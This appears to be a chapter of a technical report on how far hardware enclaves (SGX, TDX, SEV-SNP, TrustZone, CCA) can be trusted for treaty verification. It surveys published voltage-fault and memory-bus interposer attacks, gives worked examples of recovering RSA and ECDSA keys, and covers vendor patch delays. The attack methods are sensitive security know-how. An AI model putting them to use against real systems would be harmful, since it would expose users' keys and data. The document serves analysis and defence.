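Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines, so it is closer to SEV-SNP and TDX than to TrustZone. Schneider and colleagues note that Arm calls each protected virtual machine a realm. Because realms are separate from the secure world, a bug in a video-playing application should not expose a customer's virtual machine, whereas under QSEE such a bug could expose Android's memory.

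CCA's built-in attestation addresses one of TrustZone's main weaknesses for remote verification. CCA requires new processor hardware, so an update cannot add it to existing TrustZone devices. TrustZone has been on Arm's application processors since 2004, and attackers have had far less time to target CCA.

CCA may not end the fragmentation either, because Arm licenses its designs to other companies, which make the chips and supply their firmware. A verifier would have to set requirements for each manufacturer's processor and firmware. It would also have to check that the attestation report identifies both and that the processor rejects older firmware.

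## Faults induced through voltage and clock

Most of the attacks on phones exploited bugs in the secure world's software. In fault injection, the attacker makes the processor compute wrongly, usually by disturbing its voltage or clock, so the attack doesn't need a software bug. Researchers have used such faults against TrustZone, SGX and the security processor that signs AMD's attestation reports.

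### Why a processor makes arithmetic errors

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. During each step, electrical signals pass through a chain of switches, and at the next tick the processor stores whatever value has reached the end. The switches react more slowly at a lower voltage. If the voltage drops too far or the clock runs too fast, the tick comes before the signals have settled, and the processor stores a wrong value.

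A large safety margin would prevent these faults but waste power. Power use is proportional to the clock frequency and to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 10% saves 19%. Processors therefore run close to the lowest voltage that works at each speed, and many let system software adjust both settings. *Plundervolt*, by Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, notes that the margins have shrunk as chips have become smaller.

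Some operations fail sooner than others. On Intel chips, Murdock and colleagues could disturb multiplications but not additions, probably because signals take longer to pass through a multiplier. In one test, a single flipped bit made the processor calculate 2,883,520 × 8 as 6,290,944 instead of 23,068,160. A program that used this product to reserve memory would get about 27% of the memory it needed and could later overwrite other data.

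SGX's memory protection does not catch such errors because they happen inside the processor, before the result goes to memory. The hardware encrypts a wrong result just as it would a correct one.

### How one wrong signature reveals a key

StackWarp extracted an RSA key from one faulty signature, and voltage faults can do the same. Suppose the public key is N = 143 and e = 7. Only the signer knows that 143 = 11 × 13, which gives the secret exponent d = 103. The signature on the message 9 is the remainder when 9¹⁰³ is divided by 143.

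As in the StackWarp example, the signer works with each prime separately, which is about four times faster for real keys. The signer finds that 9¹⁰³ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11 and 9 when divided by 13. The only number below 143 with both remainders is 113, so 113 is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key, because 113⁷ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 143.

Now suppose a fault changes the second remainder from 9 to 10. The program combines 3 and 10 and outputs 36. This signature is invalid, since 36⁷ leaves a remainder of 75 instead of 9. But the half for 11 was correct, so 36⁷ − 9 is still divisible by 11. It is not divisible by 13. The greatest common divisor therefore reveals one of the primes:

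gcd(36⁷ − 9, 143) = gcd(75 − 9, 143) = gcd(66, 143) = 11.

Computers can find greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers far too large to factor. The attacker doesn't need to know what the fault changed, as long as it corrupted only one half of the calculation. When Murdock and colleagues kept the voltage low for an entire RSA calculation, the results were useless, presumably because both halves were wrong. With a shorter voltage drop, they recovered a 2,048-bit key from a single faulty result.

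Recovering an AES key takes a little more work. The attacker compares a correct and a faulty encryption of the same data. An error in one byte near the end of the calculation spreads in a known pattern, which rules out most possible keys. Searching the remaining keys takes about 4.3 billion trial encryptions on average. Murdock and colleagues extracted a full 128-bit key from an enclave in a couple of minutes, including the time to cause the fault.

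### Faults triggered by software

CLKSCREW, which Tang and colleagues published in 2017, was the first such attack on a trusted execution environment. It used the overclocking controls of a Nexus 6 phone to run the processor too fast while it executed TrustZone code. The researchers extracted AES keys from the secure world, and they also got past an RSA signature check and ran their own program there. The attack required control of the phone's system software but no extra equipment. Nilsson and colleagues point out that CLKSCREW did not affect SGX, because the controls it used are specific to Arm-based systems.

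VoltJockey changed the voltage instead of the clock. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) cites two VoltJockey papers from 2019, one on TrustZone and one on SGX.

Plundervolt and V0LTpwn both attacked SGX at about the same time by lowering the processor's voltage, which an administrator could do through an undocumented interface on Intel's Core processors. According to Murdock and colleagues, Plundervolt affected every Core processor with SGX from the Skylake generation onward. *V0LTpwn* (2019) reports faults on several generations of Intel processors. Its attack also kept the core's second thread busy, which raised the temperature and made faults easier to cause.

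The attacker has to find a voltage low enough to cause errors but not so low that the machine crashes. That voltage varies even between chips of the same model. One processor that Murdock and colleagues tested stayed stable at about 250 millivolts below normal voltage, while two others with the same model number crashed at about 160 millivolts below. Temperature also made a difference.

Plundervolt could also disturb the instructions that derive an enclave's keys and authenticate its reports to other enclaves on the same machine. This makes attestation fail but does not forge it. Murdock and colleagues warned that the incorrect keys might reveal something about the chip's permanent secret, but they did not pursue this.

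### Intel's fix

Murdock and colleagues reported Plundervolt to Intel in June 2019. Intel rated the flaw's severity 7.9 out of 10, according to TechCentral.ie's *Remote hackers can modify CPU voltage to steal secrets from Intel SGX*. An update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, turned off the voltage interface. A microcode update then added the interface's status to SGX attestation. If the interface is on, the verifier receives a warning that the machine's configuration needs to change.

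Intel could have limited the voltage to a safe range, but the safe range depends on the individual chip, its speed, its temperature and its age. Restoring the normal voltage whenever an enclave starts would not work either, because all the cores share one supply and software on another core could lower the voltage again while the enclave was running.

The fix depended on motherboard makers, who distribute BIOS updates. *SGX.Fail* explains that these companies must test each update carefully on each product, because a bad one can damage the board. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) found that two of its three test machines still allowed software to lower the voltage with the latest BIOS installed. A treaty verifier can handle this problem by rejecting any machine whose attestation carries the warning.

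### Faults triggered by hardware

Attestation can show that a software control is off, but it does not cover the wiring on the motherboard. On the Intel systems that Chen and colleagues studied, a separate voltage regulator chip powers the processor. The processor sends the regulator commands to set the voltage, and the regulator does not check where they come from. VoltPillager, a small circuit board connected to the wires between the two chips, sends the regulator its own commands.

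The equipment for VoltPillager cost about $30, and the attacker had to open the computer but not the processor. With fixed settings, the attack caused a fault in 53 of 60 runs. It also controlled the timing well, with three-quarters of the faults falling within 300 repetitions of the same point in a loop. The researchers extracted an AES key from an unmodified sample program for Microsoft's enclave toolkit. Causing the fault took less than 15 seconds, and computing the key took about two minutes on a 16-core processor. The researchers ruined one motherboard with a short circuit while learning how the voltage commands worked.

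VoltPillager also revealed a new kind of error. At a low enough voltage, the processor seemed to delay storing a value, so the next instruction read the old one. In one test, a program was supposed to reduce any number above 4 to 4. The check apparently read an old value, and the program went on with 7. Like SIGY's false exceptions, such a fault might let a treaty prover get a false figure past the verification software without affecting the software's attestation.

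Chen and colleagues reported the attack to Intel in March 2020. In May, Intel replied that opening the case and tampering with the hardware was "out of scope for SGX threat model" and that it would not address the issue further. The faults are much the same as those Intel had rated 7.9, but causing them requires opening the case. Chen and colleagues tested seventh- and ninth-generation Core i3 processors, so their results do not show how well the attack works on current servers or against TDX. They wrote on the project's website that neither a microcode update nor a new processor generation was likely to prevent such attacks.

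Some voltage regulators, mainly on server and gaming motherboards, also accept commands over a management bus that they share with other components. PMFault (2023) used a server's management path to reach the voltage regulator. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) lists PMFault as an SGX vulnerability. Disabling the processor's own voltage interface does not block commands sent over the management bus. A data center's owner also controls the management system and may be able to use it to send these commands without opening each server.

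### AMD's security processor

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes an attack that induces faults in AMD's security processor instead of the protected virtual machine. When the chip starts, permanent code in the security processor loads a public key from a separate memory chip and compares its hash with a stored value. The processor then uses this key to check whether to accept firmware. A brief voltage drop during the comparison could make the startup code accept the attacker's key, which would let the attacker load their own firmware.

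Attacking at startup has the advantage that a failed attempt only requires a restart, whereas a fault that crashes an enclave may lose the secret the attacker wanted. Each attempt took about three seconds, and the equipment, which cost about $42, retried automatically. Fewer than 0.2% of attempts succeeded, but the average time to a success was 13.5 minutes on a first-generation EPYC processor (Zen 1) and 46.5 minutes on a third-generation one (Zen 3, or Milan). Finding suitable settings for a new chip took less than six hours.

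In one of their two uses of the attack, the researchers installed altered firmware on a Zen 2 system. The firmware ignored a customer's ban on debugging, which let them decrypt a virtual machine's memory. It did not change the virtual machine's measurement, so the machine's attestation would still have looked correct.

The researchers also extracted the secrets behind the attestation keys of all three generations. On Milan, these included the root seed that BadFuse later obtained with software alone. With that seed, an attacker could forge the chip's reports from anywhere, for any firmware version.

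AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. It can update the firmware that the security processor loads, but it cannot change the permanent startup code in chips it has already sold, and the fault happens before any updated firmware runs. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Zen 1 to Zen 3 and did not test later designs.

*faulTPM* (2023) extended this work to AMD's firmware TPM, a function of the security processor that stores keys and can be set to release them only if the computer started correctly. A voltage fault exposed the chip's unique secret, which unlocked the TPM's stored data. This defeated Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption where it relied on the TPM alone. Where the user also had a PIN, the protection was only as strong as the PIN. Treaty software that kept its keys in such a TPM would have the same weakness.

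| Attack | Access and equipment | Hardware attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLKSCREW (2017) | Control of the phone's system software | TrustZone on a Nexus 6 | AES keys stolen; attacker's program runs in the secure world |
| VoltJockey (2019) | Control of system software | TrustZone and SGX | Faults in protected code |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Administrator rights | SGX on Intel Core, Skylake onward | RSA and AES keys stolen |
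| V0LTpwn (2019) | Malicious software on the machine | SGX on several Intel generations | Enclave's results altered |
| VoltPillager (2021) | Open case; about $30 | SGX on seventh- and ninth-generation Core | RSA and AES keys stolen |
| *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) | Open case; about $42 | AMD EPYC, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Memory decrypted; attestation keys stolen |
| *faulTPM* (2023) | Physical access | AMD's firmware TPM | Stored keys exposed |
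| PMFault (2023) | Server's management path | SGX | Voltage changed without the processor's own interface |

### Protecting the power supply

Making the regulator check that commands come from the processor would stop the simplest version of VoltPillager. But Chen and colleagues conclude, as do Buhren and Krachenfels, that it would not stop a determined attacker, who could alter the regulator's output or replace the regulator. Chen and colleagues add that a malicious cloud provider could order motherboards with the attack built in. A state could also order such motherboards.

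Intel's fourth-generation processors had the voltage regulator inside the processor package, though later generations dropped this design. An internal regulator makes tampering harder, but the package still draws its power from outside. Attackers can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses, without touching the power supply.

### Glitch detectors

A glitch detector measures the voltage inside the chip and stops the processor if the voltage drops. Smartcards commonly have one, and Nvidia has patented a design in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other. The voltage readings available on Intel processors are too slow for this because they update only about once every 1,000 microseconds. A VoltPillager drop can last 20 microseconds, so a reading would catch only about one such drop in 50. Even a fast detector may miss voltage changes of a shape its designers did not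 expect.

A prover could buy spare chips of the same model, learn which voltage changes the detector misses, and use those changes on declared machines. Chips vary, so it would probably have to adjust the voltage and timing for each one. The AMD results suggest that this adjustment takes hours, and the failed attempts leave no evidence if the chip only restarts.

A detector would deter cheating more if it left a permanent mark or erased the chip's keys. Suppose a chip erased its attestation key after ten detected faults. In the best settings that Buhren and Krachenfels found for Zen 3, 6 of 4,653 attempts succeeded. If that rate applied and the detector caught every failure, the prover would have about a 1.3% chance of success on each chip and would ruin about 77 chips for each key obtained. A verifier would notice if that many declared processors lost their keys. Ruining undeclared processors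 would cost the prover only money, so the verifier would have to accept only keys from processors on its list. Practice could raise the success rate well above 6 in 4,653, and ordinary power problems might erase some keys.

### Redundant computation

Software can protect itself by checking its results. In the RSA example, the program would raise 36 to the power of 7, get 75 instead of 9, and discard the signature. This check takes little computation because the public exponent is usually small, and some cryptographic libraries do it by default. For AES, the program can decrypt its output and compare it with the original data, but this doubles the computation.

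Protecting all the other code is harder. Murdock and colleagues counted 23 multiplications in the supporting code of a minimal enclave built with Intel's toolkit and 203 in Microsoft's equivalent. A compiler could duplicate every vulnerable instruction and compare the results, though this would slow the program somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that the same fault was very unlikely to occur twice in nearby instructions, but they called for more research.

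That finding is less reassuring if the prover can practice on spare processors running the same software. It could look for a fault that affects both copies in the same way, or one that disrupts the comparison. Murdock and colleagues suggested running the copies in parallel on two cores or two threads of one core. But all the cores on their test machines shared a voltage supply, so one voltage drop would reach both copies. Running the second copy on a separate machine avoids the shared supply, but a prover who owns both machines can attack both.

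Redundancy inside an enclave also doesn't protect an attestation key stored elsewhere on the chip. Buhren and Krachenfels propose that AMD derive the key from a hash of the firmware instead of from its version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive a different key than the genuine firmware does, and a verifier could reject its signatures. However, every firmware update, even one unrelated to security, would change the key. The permanent startup code would also have to compute the hash correctly, so that step would need its own protection against faults.

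## Devices on the memory bus

Voltage attacks disturb the processor's calculations, but an attacker who can reach a server's memory slots can instead attack the traffic between the processor and its memory. In 2024 and 2025, researchers did this with equipment costing between $10 and $1,000, and forged attestations that Intel's verification software accepted.

### What the servers gave up

Intel's server chips lack the counter tree that protected the first version of SGX, so ciphertexts repeat and an attacker can replay old ones. Removing the tree let enclaves use far more memory. Published limits vary, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of about 2,000. Intel removed the tree rather than extend it in either of two ways that Johnson and colleagues describe. The first was to store more counters on the chip, which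 would have taken about 2,000 times as much on-chip storage because that storage grows in proportion to the memory protected. The second was to add four more levels to the tree, each of which could add a memory read.

Intel made a different choice for the wires between processors in two-processor servers. These wires are also exposed, and Intel protects SGX traffic on them with counter-based encryption that detects both altered and replayed messages. This adds much less overhead on a link, where each end only has to count messages, than it would in memory. Memory would need a counter for every line, and the processor would have to check that nobody had replaced the counter with an old one.

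### BadRAM: false information about memory size

Every memory module has a small chip, the SPD chip, that stores the module's size and other details. The computer's firmware reads it at startup. BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, changes the recorded size so that the module appears larger than it is.

Suppose a module has eight cells and an attacker rewrites its SPD chip to report sixteen. The processor now uses four-bit addresses, but the module uses only the last three bits. Addresses 0011 (3) and 1011 (11) therefore lead to the same cell. If a confidential virtual machine owns address 3, AMD's page-ownership table stops the hypervisor from using it. The table has a separate entry for address 11, which the virtual machine does not own, so the hypervisor can use that address to overwrite the virtual machine's data or put back an old ciphertext.

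*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) defeated SEV-SNP's attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to the memory module. Some attackers may not need to touch the module. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) reports that some manufacturers leave the module's SPD chip unlocked to support features such as colored lighting, which lets an administrator rewrite it from software. A compromised BIOS could also enable the attack. A treaty prover controls the BIOS on its own servers, so it might be able to alter many machines without opening them.

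AMD treated BadRAM as a vulnerability. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists it under a CVE with a severity of 5.3 out of 10. AMD also added a startup check for different addresses that lead to the same memory.

Intel's server SGX and TDX already had such checks, which kept BadRAM from working on them. Johnson and colleagues had identified the danger in 2021, when they described what Intel would lose by dropping the tree. They separated two cases:

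- An ordinary address leads to enclave memory. The ownership mark stored with each line reveals this when an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, and the processor then disables SGX.
- Two enclave addresses lead to the same memory. Both carry the correct mark, so the processor cannot detect the overlap while the machine is running. Trusted firmware instead tests the enclave addresses at startup to make sure that none overwrites another.

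### Battering RAM: changing addresses after startup

A check that runs only at startup can't detect changes made later. The Battering RAM attack, published in 2025 by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that passes every address through unchanged while the machine boots. The attacker then flips a switch, and the device redirects chosen addresses to other parts of memory. The attack gets past both Intel's original checks and the ones AMD added after BadRAM. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros.

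The result depends on how each company uses its encryption keys. SGX enclaves share one key, so encryption does not separate them once an attacker has got around the ownership checks. Intel acknowledged in its response that the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory, and that an attacker could use this to reach attestation keys. AMD gives each virtual machine its own key, but the attacker can still corrupt a virtual machine's encrypted memory or replay old contents.

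Battering RAM works on DDR4 memory, an older standard than the DDR5 in current servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affects all systems with DDR4, particularly those running confidential workloads in public clouds.

### How repeated ciphertext reveals a key

WireTap and TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, use interposers that record the data passing between the processor and its memory without altering it. For some programs, repeated ciphertexts in the recording are enough to recover a signing key.

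To make an ECDSA signature, a program multiplies a public point on a curve by a secret number k. Programs commonly calculate a small table of multiples in advance and process k a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, the program copies the matching table entry to a working area in memory. As with CipherLeaks, constant-time code does not help, because it still writes different values to the working area for different bits of k.

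Suppose that the program handles two bits at a time, the table has four entries, and k is 10001110 in binary, which is 142. The observer sees the last column below. (Real ciphertexts are much longer.)

| Step | Bits of k | Table entry copied | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 7F |
| 2 | 00 | 0 | C4 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 1A |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 7F |

The attacker can tell from the repeated 7F that steps 1 and 4 used the same bits, but not what those bits were. To learn that, the attacker needs a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to a table entry. The attacker can compile one because the entries are public and only the order in which the program uses them is secret. If the dictionary lists 7F as entry 2, C4 as entry 0 and 1A as entry 3, the attacker can read k from the ciphertexts on the bus.

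As with TDXdown, k reveals the private key d. Rearranging the signature formula gives

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

With toy values n = 211, h = 10, r = 5, s = 192 and k = 142, the product s·k is 27,264, which leaves a remainder of 45 when divided by 211. Subtracting h gives 35, and dividing by r gives the private key, 7. The attacker does this without decrypting any memory or learning the memory encryption key.

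### From WireTap to TEE.fail

WireTap, disclosed in September 2025, used this approach on SGX servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted the server's attestation key with an interposer built from secondhand parts for less than $1,000. The attack took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

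TEE.fail followed in October and extended the attack to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers and AMD Zen 5 servers. Their equipment again cost less than $1,000, and they write that a computer hobbyist could assemble it from secondhand parts.

The interposer could observe only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight modules, or 16 DDR5 channels, to activate SGX or TDX. It also could not observe data that stayed in a cache, because that data never crosses the bus. The researchers overcame both problems by controlling the operating system, which let them choose where the target data was stored, force it out to memory and pause the enclave at the right moments. Page-fault attacks had used this kind of control since 2015. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, also notes that TEE.fail needs a compromised kernel and says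 the attack takes three minutes.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attacked a more valuable key than WireTap did. That key is the Provisioning Certification Key, which vouches for the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. They recovered it from a single signing operation and used it to vouch for attestation keys of their own, so they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked without Intel's Quoting Enclave.

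### The fall in cost

Earlier work had suggested that most people could not afford to attack the memory bus. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) presented Membuster, an attack that observes the unencrypted addresses on the bus and infers a program's secrets from its pattern of memory accesses. Chuang and colleagues attribute to that paper a cost of about $170,000 for an interposer setup. Chuang and colleagues' own setup cost less than 1/170 of that amount, and the Battering RAM setup cost less than 1/3,000.

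The new results show that physical attacks don't require expensive equipment or a controlled laboratory, contrary to what companies that use trusted execution environments had often argued. The lower price matters less for a treaty, because a state could easily have afforded $170,000. But the results also show that the attacks don't depend on rare equipment whose sale a verifier might monitor. The prover can also remove the interposer after extracting a key. An inspector who opens the server a month later may then find nothing, while the prover continues to sign false reports with the key.

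### Forged attestations

Both teams tested their keys on services that people were using. The forum post reports that WireTap's forged quotes passed Intel's verification library and that the researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of one of these, Secret Network, and received the secret seed that the network's trusted nodes share.

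Intel's system rated the machines in the TEE.fail experiments as "UpToDate", the status for machines with all current security updates. Chuang and colleagues used a key from such a machine against BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX virtual machines. Its operators are not supposed to see pending transactions. A dishonest operator with a forged attestation could extract the service's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

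The researchers also attacked Secret Network, using the interposer to take a private key directly from the network's own enclave rather than forging anything. That key gave them the master key that all the network's nodes share. Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would therefore be only a partial solution, since any enclave that handles a valuable key in a similar way is open to the same attack. On a Zen 5 processor from AMD, the researchers could likewise still extract signing keys that OpenSSL was using inside a confidential virtual machine, because Ciphertext Hiding does not cover the memory bus.

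### GPU workloads without protection

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. The GPU's own report shows only that a genuine Nvidia chip is running in confidential mode somewhere. The user relies on the separately attested software in the virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work.

A forged TDX attestation removes that assurance. Suppose computer A has a GPU in confidential mode and computer B has an unprotected one. The attacker runs the user's job on B, signs a false TDX report for B's software, and attaches a genuine GPU report from A. Both reports pass the user's checks. Chuang and colleagues confirmed that they could present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. They did this with two applications built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other is an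 interface to a large language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection.

A treaty verifier can therefore trust a GPU's attestation only as much as the attestation of the processor beside it. A prover could show the verifier genuine reports from a few GPUs while the declared work ran on others. Tying each GPU's identity to a particular server would make this substitution harder, but the verifier would need evidence of the tie from a source other than the server's own report, which can be forged.

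### What each attack left intact

The four attacks have different limits. "Untested" in the table means that the researchers did not try the attack, which is weak evidence that it would fail.

| Attack | Method | Broken | Not broken or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | False memory-size data | SEV-SNP | Server SGX and TDX, which check for overlapping addresses at startup |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Redirects addresses on DDR4 | SGX on third-generation Xeon; SEV-SNP | TDX untested; Intel claims added protection from its integrity mode |
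| WireTap (2025) | Records DDR4 traffic | SGX on third-generation Xeon | TDX untested; does not alter memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Records DDR5 traffic | SGX and TDX on recent Xeons; SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | AMD's attestation key and Nvidia's GPU keys not extracted; does not alter memory |

Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that neither DDR4 team could test TDX. TEE.fail broke TDX a few weeks later. Keysight also points out that one leaked key can undermine trust in every platform of the same type. A list of declared machines limits this damage.

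### The vendors' responses

Intel and AMD continued to treat interposer attacks as out of scope when TEE.fail appeared. Intel applied that position to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD again ruled out any mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The Hacker News reports that Arm takes the same view of physical attacks.

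Intel recommended one existing feature against Battering RAM, the cryptographic integrity mode available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. If an attacker uses a redirected address to plant data in a victim's memory, the authentication code stored with the data will not match the victim's address and key, so the victim's next read should fail. Intel says only that the mode "can provide additional protection against alias-based attacks".

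In this mode, the codes take up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors, which Intel acknowledges reduces reliability. A more capable interposer can still carry out a replay by restoring a line together with its code. The codes also do not stop ciphertexts from repeating, so the mode does not prevent the dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on.

The TEE.fail researchers built a public bot that issued fake attestations signed with a stolen genuine key. Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 and told verifiers to download them again. Verifiers with the new list should reject the bot's attestations, but the sample verification tool distributed with the bot carries an old list and still accepts them. Intel could act because the researchers had reported the attack and published their forgeries, but it would have no reason to revoke a key that a state had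 extracted in secret.

### Is physical access a fair exclusion?

The vendors never promised this protection for their server products. An early Intel white paper on TDX already excludes physical replay. The remaining protection is useful to many cloud customers because it keeps out administrators who can log in to a server but cannot physically open it, as well as remote attackers who have taken over the hypervisor.

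Enclaves, however, are sold for exactly the situation in which someone else has physical access. Schneier describes their purpose as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Whoever runs the chip can usually open the case. Enclaves were supposed to let customers stop trusting the cloud company, and they fail at this if customers have to trust it not to open the case. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) adds that users cannot tell where a server is, and that it is unclear whether a government could compel a cloud company to attack its own enclaves.

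Chuang and colleagues find that the gap is widest in blockchain services. Many of these services let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location, and advertise that users don't need to trust the operators. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks removes most of the benefit for these services. The same is true for a treaty, because the prover operates the hardware.

Services have responded by trying to verify where a machine is located. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining a TDX attestation with one from a TPM, a separate security component whose certificate the cloud provider issues. Both attestations contain measurements of the same system, so if they match, a verifier can conclude that the virtual machine is running on that provider's hardware. The prototype used Google Cloud. A stricter approach is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Chuang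 and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting one or both of these measures, and the WireTap team advised networks not to admit arbitrary machines as trusted nodes.

These measures replace trust in the chip with trust in whoever guards it. That may satisfy a customer who trusts Google, but a treaty verifier would be relying on certificates from the prover's own cloud company. A list of accepted processors is more useful if the verifier's inspectors, not the prover, confirm where those processors are and prevent anyone from opening the servers.

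### Prospects for a hardware fix

Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption engine in existing processors through a microcode update. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Developers can still randomize every write that involves a secret.

New processors would need two changes. To defeat dictionaries, the encryption must produce a different ciphertext for each write, which requires a counter or random value for every line of memory. An 8-byte counter for each 64-byte line would take 128 gigabytes on a server with 1 terabyte of memory. To defeat replay, the processor must also detect when an attacker restores an old counter along with the old data, which was the purpose of the tree that Intel removed. Chuang and colleagues say that more research is needed on encryption that provides both guarantees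 for large memories.

The vendors have said little about their plans. In its 2026 paper on memory protection, Intel says only that future implementations "may support additional encryption modes", and gives no description or date. AMD briefly mentions physical attack mitigations for the EPYC 9006 series but does not say whether they cover the memory bus. Until a vendor publishes a design and outside researchers test it with an interposer, a verifier should assume that anyone with unsupervised access to a server's memory slots can extract the server's keys.

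## How quickly flaws are found, patched and revoked

Intel and AMD have left the memory-bus attacks unpatched, but they have issued updates for most of the other flaws. An update helps a treaty verifier only if machines without it stop passing attestation, which can happen long after the flaw becomes public. Five dates matter in the life of a flaw:

1. Researchers report it privately to the vendor.
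2. It becomes public.
3. The vendor issues a patch.
4. The owner of each machine installs the patch.
5. Attestation begins to reject machines without it.

A patch usually comes out by the time a flaw is made public, because Intel and most of the industry generally wait for a fix before publishing (Intel, 2026). The machine's owner then decides whether to install it. A cloud company normally wants the patch, but a treaty prover who plans to use the flaw does not. Only the fifth date limits how long that prover can keep using the flaw.

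### The ÆPIC Leak timeline

For ÆPIC Leak, which let an administrator read leftover enclave data from Intel processors, these dates were months apart. According to the timeline on the website of the survey *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers told Intel about the flaw on 5 December 2021. It became public 247 days later, on 9 August 2022. The first TCB recovery came 112 days after that, on 29 November 2022, and some popular servers and desktops did not get one until January 2023.

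For those 112 days, the attack code was public and Intel's attestation service still rated unpatched machines as trusted. Intel had planned the recovery for 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. It chose the earlier date only after van Schaik and colleagues showed the company what the delay made possible.

Updates can also cause problems. Intel had planned to start enforcing an earlier set of 2022 updates through attestation on 19 July 2022, but postponed enforcement after some products had trouble with the updates. It then aimed to start no later than 18 April 2023. A verifier that requires every patch on the day of its release may therefore require one that does not work properly.

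### How long motherboard makers took

Intel distributed SGX fixes through motherboard makers' BIOS updates, because it could not trust the operating system to install them. For *SGX.Fail*, van Schaik and colleagues measured how long this took. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI and searched the files for Intel's fixes to six SGX flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2020. Of the roughly 173,000 microcode updates they found, about 5,300 were the first to fix one of the flaws on a particular product.

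The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release a fix for half its product lines. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. Some products had the fix before disclosure, while others got it many months later. In an earlier study of ordinary software, 78.8% of flaws had a fix by the day they became public.

The true delays were probably longer, because the calculation left out products that never received a fix and measured when an update became available, not when owners installed it. Owners usually have to install BIOS updates by hand, and the researchers suspect that many never do.

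They also found a median delay of 61 days for Intel and 98 for AMD across all microcode updates, whether or not these concerned security. The AMD figure is less certain because Lenovo's apparent delay of 1,043 days may be an artifact of the method.

### Secret Network

Secret Network, the blockchain later compromised by the memory-bus attacks, exposed its master key in 2022 by accepting machines with a known flaw. The network keeps its users' transactions private by processing them inside SGX enclaves. All the enclaves share the master key, called the consensus seed, and derive the keys to every transaction from it. When a new machine joins, an existing enclave checks its attestation and sends it the seed.

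Van Schaik and colleagues bought a Hewlett Packard server with a Rocket Lake processor and joined the network in the ordinary way. Machines that propose new blocks needed a deposit of about $35,100, but others needed only a valid attestation. Intel's service approved the server even though it was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak. The researchers then recovered the key that protected the stored seed and used the seed to decrypt one of their own transactions. Anyone with the seed could have read every private transaction since the network launched its private contracts in 2020.

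The network stopped admitting machines on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers confirmed the problem and 56 days after ÆPIC Leak became public. According to the SGX.Fail website, an attacker in that period could join without special skill by buying a suitable computer and following the instructions. Extracting the seed was harder, but the attacker could do it later because the seed was already stored on their machine.

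Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That estimate would miss an attacker who used an approved machine to pass the seed to an unregistered, vulnerable one. The network planned to replace the seed, but this would protect only later transactions.

A treaty verifier would face the same limit with any secret it sends to a prover's enclave. It can refuse to send more secrets once a flaw becomes known, but it cannot take back those it has already sent.

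The episode also showed that a verifier doesn't have to wait for Intel's schedule. Each attestation contained a group number that corresponded to a processor type and microcode version. Intel does not publish the list of groups, but it helped the network identify and exclude the ones vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak. A treaty could require the vendor, as soon as it learns of a flaw, to tell the verifier which groups are vulnerable.

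### PowerDVD

Secret Network accepted a vulnerable machine because Intel rated it as trusted. PowerDVD, CyberLink's program for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a computer, used SGX to hide the keys that decrypt the discs. CyberLink let it accept machines that Intel had already marked as out of date, because requiring BIOS updates would have stopped many customers from playing their discs.

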